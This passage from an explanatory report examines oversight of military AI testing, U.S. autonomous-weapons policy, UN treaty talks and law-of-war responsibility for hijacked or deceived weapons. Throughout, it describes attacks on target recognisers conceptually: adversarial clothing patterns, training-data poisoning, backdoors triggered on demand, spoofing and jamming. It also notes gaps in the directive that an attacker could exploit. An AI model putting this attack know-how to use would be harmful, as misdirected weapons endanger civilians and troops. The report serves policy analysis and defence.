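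Oversight is weakest for the programmes that the Pentagon buys fastest. About 110 programmes use a rapid route called the middle tier of acquisition, and DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of them in February 2026. Staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of such programmes.

The public can also see less of the results. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports to a network that requires a military access card. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's reason, that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have demanded an explanation, and Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons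 testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says DOT&E is legally required to publish the reports online.

The Pentagon's concern is reasonable for new reports but less so for old ones, which any interested government could have downloaded years ago. Closing off the old reports mainly affects people who didn't keep copies, including taxpayers and soldiers who might want to know whether a weapon failed its cyber tests.

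### British and NATO work

Public work in Britain and other NATO countries covers parts of what SABER is trying to combine. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia runs Locked Shields, a yearly exercise in which national teams defend simulated networks against a red team. The exercise trains the defenders rather than testing a particular weapon. In the Dutch studies described earlier, TNO attacked recognisers directly, but used recorded pictures and not a weapon in the field.

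RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, commissioned by Britain's Foreign Office and published on 29 September 2026, uses five scenarios to examine how attacks on military AI could affect relations between states. It involved no weapon tests. One of its findings is that governments may struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction, and could blame the wrong country or escalate a conflict by mistake. RAND recommends reviewing every significant incident to establish its cause.

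Ordinary test results would help investigators judge whether a weapon had been attacked. If a recogniser missed 10 per cent of vehicles in realistic trials but misses 40 per cent in one valley, they have a reason to look for patches, decoys or a poisoned update. They would still have to rule out bad weather and unfamiliar ground. An army that never measured the normal miss rate might not notice the change.

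## What do law and policy require, and who answers for a hijacked weapon?

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons calls for protection against hacking and deception but sets no measurable standard, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered a rewrite within 90 days. No treaty deals specifically with hijacked weapons. Under the general law of war, a hacker who takes full control of a weapon is responsible for what it hits, but lawyers disagree about whether someone who only misleads the weapon is also responsible.

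### What the American directive requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, the 2023 source of the definitions in the first section. It requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Designers must add cybersecurity and anti-tamper measures in proportion to the harm an intruder could cause. A long-range weapon with a large warhead should therefore have stronger protection than a small drone, but the directive doesn't specify how much.

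The weapon must also complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further instructions from an operator. Jamming blocks those instructions, so a weapon that may lose its link must be able to stop by itself. Even then, the rule helps only if the weapon can detect that it has left its limits. The spoofed munition in the grain lorry example calculated that its target was inside the permitted square, so the rule would not have made it stop.

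Testers must repeat cyber tests during development, confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI with new data, and test later software changes. These duties apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon. But DOT&E oversees few programmes on the fast purchasing route, so often no independent office will check that an autonomous weapon bought that way went through the tests.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before formal development and again before use. Weapons meant to work only semi-autonomously are exempt, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, its targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. That requirement is hard to reconcile with retraining in the field. If a recogniser has several new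 versions in a day, the three officials can't examine them all, so somebody has to decide which changes are substantial.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in an urgent case, but the waiver doesn't cover the cybersecurity and testing requirements.

The directive has two gaps an attacker could exploit. It doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so a surveillance drone that passes a false target to an armed one falls outside it. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons also depends on how the Pentagon intends to use them. Some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A hacker can ignore doctrine and policy, so reviewers should look at everything the software can do.

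### The order to rewrite it

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. It requires the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The deadline was 3 September, but as of late November the 2023 version still seems to be the latest public one.

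A week after the signing, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, sent Hegseth a list of questions. Gallego (2026) objected to the short deadline and to the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He also pointed out that an accident with an autonomous weapon could lead a host country to restrict American bases or flights, which gives an enemy a reason to cause such an accident. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and how it would prevent manipulation designed to make weapons hit friendly troops or civilians. He doesn't claim in the letter that any country has tried such manipulation.

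Hegseth answers such concerns by saying that delay is dangerous too. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said on 30 September, when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Speed can improve security, because a quick repair gives an enemy less time to exploit a known flaw or a stolen recogniser. But this argument supports fast repairs, not skipping the first search for flaws, which saves time only once and leaves the flaws in every weapon the army buys.

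Just Security argues for clearer definitions instead of an overhaul. In its example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance flight saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one. This also matters for deception, because a swarm allowed to search the area could strike dummy tanks or tractors that nobody had selected.

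The Pentagon has issued two documents with conflicting aims since the memorandum. One, an instruction on software that took effect on 8 September, requires developers to treat AI-written code as unverified, review it for security flaws and have a person approve any change to safety-critical or security-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also record which models and significant datasets they used to write or test the software. These rules would help keep malicious code out of a flight computer, but they cover software that AI helps to write, whereas a recogniser learns its behaviour from pictures.

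The other document speeds up approval of weapons that bring down drones. Officials must cut the time for security approval of tested systems from months to days or weeks and finish most legal reviews within ten days, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. They may not repeat a safety review of the same weapon in the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Anyone who refuses a request must explain why in writing. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported on 10 November that Hegseth had reissued the memo with corrections. Reusing old test results is sensible for an unchanged radar or gun but riskier for a recogniser, because a new enemy tactic can make those results useless even when the weapon hasn't changed.

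### Congress and other governments

The directive is policy, not law, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. Congress has set some limits through its annual defence acts. The fiscal 2024 act requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days. The fiscal 2025 act requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act, signed in December 2025, goes furthest on security. It requires a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of military AI, and security requirements for the AI the Pentagon buys that address tampering and supplier risks. None of these laws sets a minimum level of performance that a recogniser must reach under attack.

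Britain's rules are similarly general. Under the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, its AI systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, and a 2024 directive sets out who has to check this and when. Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any. Ukraine's ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack is more specific, but it covers who makes the decision and doesn't address how well the weapon resists interference.

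China publishes little about the rules for its own forces. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and gave five characteristics: they are lethal, act without human control from start to finish, can't be stopped once launched, strike indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Outside analysts usually think a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable. If so, an abort link would be enough to make a weapon acceptable, even if an enemy could easily jam the link.

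### Two more years of talks in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In 2019 its members endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, a state that develops or acquires such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and data spoofing, and the risk that terrorists might obtain them. The principles aren't binding, and a state can comply with this one by considering these issues without acting on them.

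A group of government experts has since worked on a longer text and met twice in 2026, in March and from 31 August to 4 September, according to the UN's *Provisional agenda*. The latest public version seems to be the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. It describes an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This wording may suit networked weapons better than the American definition, because the sensor, the recogniser and the warhead could be on three different platforms. But the experts agreed on the wording only provisionally, on the understanding that no part of the text is final until the whole text is.

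The text also states that responsibility can't pass to a machine, a point the campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed in *Box V* (2026). A government therefore couldn't excuse a strike by blaming its software, but it could still blame an enemy who had interfered with the software.

The experts' mandate ended in 2026. In March of that year, the chair of the expert talks called progress urgent (Le Poidevin, 2026). By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the existing text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The treaty's members met in November to decide what to do next. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. But the treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, and opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers weakened the agreement, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer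 robots agree to more talks* (2026).

On 21 November the members agreed to spend two more years preparing an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", but Brazil's ambassador said in AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Until there is a new agreement, responsibility for a hijacked weapon depends on the existing law of war.

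### A hacker steers a seized weapon into civilians

Under the law of war, an attacker may aim only at military targets, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain, and must take feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. The other side has lighter duties. It must take constant care to spare civilians, but it doesn't have to weigh the harm against the gain. Which duties apply to each side therefore depends on who counts as the attacker.

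Responsibility is clearest when a hacker seizes a drone and flies it into a market. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, treats the hacker as the attacker, as does the Oslo Manual, a 2020 statement of the law by a group of experts. It isn't binding, but it reflects a fair degree of agreement. Under its Rule 45, anyone who takes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use, according to how much control they have and for how long. Deliberately steering it at civilians is a war crime. A government is also responsible if the hacker serves in its army, but it is responsible for a volunteer only if it directed or controlled the operation, which is often hard to prove.

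The drone's owner still has to monitor its weapons and step in if it sees that one has become a danger to civilians. The owner cannot do this after launch if the weapon has no communications link.

Partial control is much harder to judge. If the owner and the hacker are still fighting over the controls when the drone hits, the Oslo Manual accepts that it may be impossible to hold either responsible. William Boothby, a British lawyer who has written widely on weapons law, discusses another common case, the "parry", in which a defender pushes a weapon away from its target without choosing a new one. He argues that the defender doesn't take on an attacker's duties. On this view, if Ukrainian jamming knocks a Russian drone off course over Kyiv and it hits a block of flats, Russia is still responsible for the strike. This seems right, because otherwise a city could defend itself only by accepting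 blame for its attacker's weapons. But the jammer crew would still have to take care, for example by not pushing drones towards a hospital when open ground is just as easy to reach.

### A pattern makes the weapon strike someone else

Suppose a man fools an autonomous drone without breaking into it, by wearing a jacket whose pattern makes the drone overlook him and label a passer-by as a soldier. Nobody has publicly shown such an attack on a real weapon, but in 2017 researchers at MIT 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle from almost any angle.

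Kwik says that deceiving an enemy's sensors is generally lawful, as camouflage and smokescreens are. In his view, a pattern that only hides its wearer usually isn't an attack, because it makes the weapon less violent. If the pattern redirects the weapon, he considers what the pattern's user wanted or could foresee. The table applies his view and the Oslo Manual's to a fighter who uses such a pattern.

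| What the fighter wants or foresees | Who has the attacker's duties: Oslo Manual | Who has them: Kwik |
|---|---|---|
| The drone hits its owner's own troops, as he intends | The fighter | The fighter |
| The drone hits civilians, as he intends | The fighter | The fighter |
| He only wants to escape, but foresees that the drone will fire indiscriminately | Apparently the drone's owner, though the fighter may break his duty of care | The fighter |
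| He can't foresee where the drone will fire, or whether it will | The drone's owner | The drone's owner |

Kwik and Boothby disagree about the third row. Kwik argues that even a careful owner often can't detect a computed pattern before it works, so if only the owner had the attacker's duties, nobody who knew of the danger would have to weigh it. This is persuasive for an army that designed and tested the pattern, but less so for a fighter who knows only that his jacket "confuses drones" and may have no idea what the drone will do instead. Under his parry argument, Boothby would probably excuse both, as long as neither chose the new victim.

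Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. A civilian who wears a pattern only to stay alive would probably keep that protection, but one who wears it to turn a drone on the soldiers who launched it might not.

Lawyers could also disagree about whether it is perfidy to use a pattern that makes a recogniser label a soldier as Red Cross staff. The law forbids perfidy, which can include abusing protected status to deceive an enemy. Kwik thinks the ban is about deceiving people, and that a machine merely follows its programming. Others could reply that the weapon carries out its owner's will, so deceiving the weapon deceives its owner. The case for perfidy is stronger if a human operator sees the false label and calls off the strike.

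The foreseeability test also distinguishes ordinary poisoning from a backdoor. Someone who corrupts training data months before a battle can seldom predict where the weapon will go wrong, so Kwik thinks poisoning is less likely to count as an attack. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose when and where the weapon fails by showing it the trigger, and is therefore more likely to have an attacker's duties.

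### A state fields a weapon it knows to be insecure

In the third case, testers warn an army that an enemy could easily make the army's drone mistake buses for military lorries. The army uses the drone anyway, the enemy exploits the flaw and passengers die.

Kwik stresses that one side's violation never cancels the other's duties, so an army is still bound by its own even when the enemy may be responsible for hijacking its weapon. Boothby argues that an attacking army must do everything feasible to protect its weapons from known cyber interference that would make their use indiscriminate. The owner should first address this in the legal review it conducts before using a weapon. A commander may normally trust that review, but not once there are signs from the field that somebody has compromised the weapon.

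This duty covers only interference that the owner could have foreseen and identified, so an army that took reasonable care and still missed a sophisticated backdoor would probably not have broken it. Nor does every known flaw make a weapon unlawful. If a flaw only lets a hacker shut a missile down, the missile is less reliable but no more dangerous to civilians. The 19 flaws that one American programme office had left unrepaired can't be judged on this basis, because GAO didn't say whether an attacker could have used them to redirect the weapon.

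Even if the state is at fault, it may be hard to convict anyone. A war crime generally requires proof of what a particular person knew and intended. The tester may have known about the flaw, the buyer about the deadline and the commander about neither. Written test results help because they show who received the warning, but they could also tempt an office to test less.

### When nobody can tell who did it

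Doubt about who is responsible can be dangerous. Kwik warns that each side may deny responsibility and accuse the other of being the attacker, while civilians suffer. Lithuania's claim that Russia steered Ukrainian drones onto NATO territory shows how such a dispute could draw in countries outside the war.

Suppose a drone belonging to country A hits a town in neutral country C, and A says that its enemy B hacked it. C can see whose drone it was, but a spoofed drone's log may show a normal flight. To prove its claim, A might have to reveal how the drone navigates and where it is weak. A guilty or careless owner would also have reason to blame a hacker. To use invented figures, if hackers cause one such strike in ten, and owners blame hackers for that one and for three of the other nine, only one claim in four is true. C might therefore reasonably disbelieve A even when A is telling the truth.

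The conflict can then widen. C may retaliate against A for a strike that A didn't order, or A may persuade C to act against B over what was really a software fault. A also has to decide quickly whether its other drones are safe. If it suspects a flaw in all of them, it can ground the fleet and leave its troops exposed, or attack the supposed hackers before they strike again. In Gallego's scenario, an enemy who wants to drive American forces out of a host country only has to make the accident look like American carelessness.

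An honest owner could keep signed logs where an intruder can't alter them and agree, before any accident, to let a neutral laboratory examine the wreck in private. These steps wouldn't prove who was behind an attack, but they could help distinguish some attacks from ordinary faults.

### Does the risk of hacking justify a ban?

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. The risk of hacking adds to its case, because a weapon that behaves well in every test can still become unpredictable once an enemy knows its weaknesses. If the weapon chooses its own targets, people may not notice the error before it fires. But hacking is a poor argument for banning only autonomous weapons, because a remotely piloted drone depends more on its communications link, and an enemy who forges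 its commands can choose the victim.

Supporters of engineering and review can cite the HACMS helicopter, whose flight controls professional hackers failed to reach. A ban would also give up weapons that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast for people to respond to. The case for engineering and review is strong for flight computers and datalinks but weaker for recognisers, because no proof shows that recognisers label targets correctly and the office that should check the Pentagon's tests has lost much of its staff.

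Every modern weapon can be misled, and GAO found basic security flaws in weapons of many kinds, but a target recogniser's errors are harder to anticipate. Smoke can send a laser-guided bomb into a field or a populated area, but a commander can see the smoke and hold fire. In Kwik's example, a recognition model may cope with heavy snow and then fail because of a bumper sticker.

The risk that all networked weapons share supports security rules for all of them, including the unarmed drones that the American directive leaves out. The additional risk in weapons that recognise targets supports a narrower rule, a ban on letting them choose their own targets where civilians are likely to be present. A hacked or deceived weapon can still go wrong in an empty stretch of sea, but it would endanger far fewer people there.
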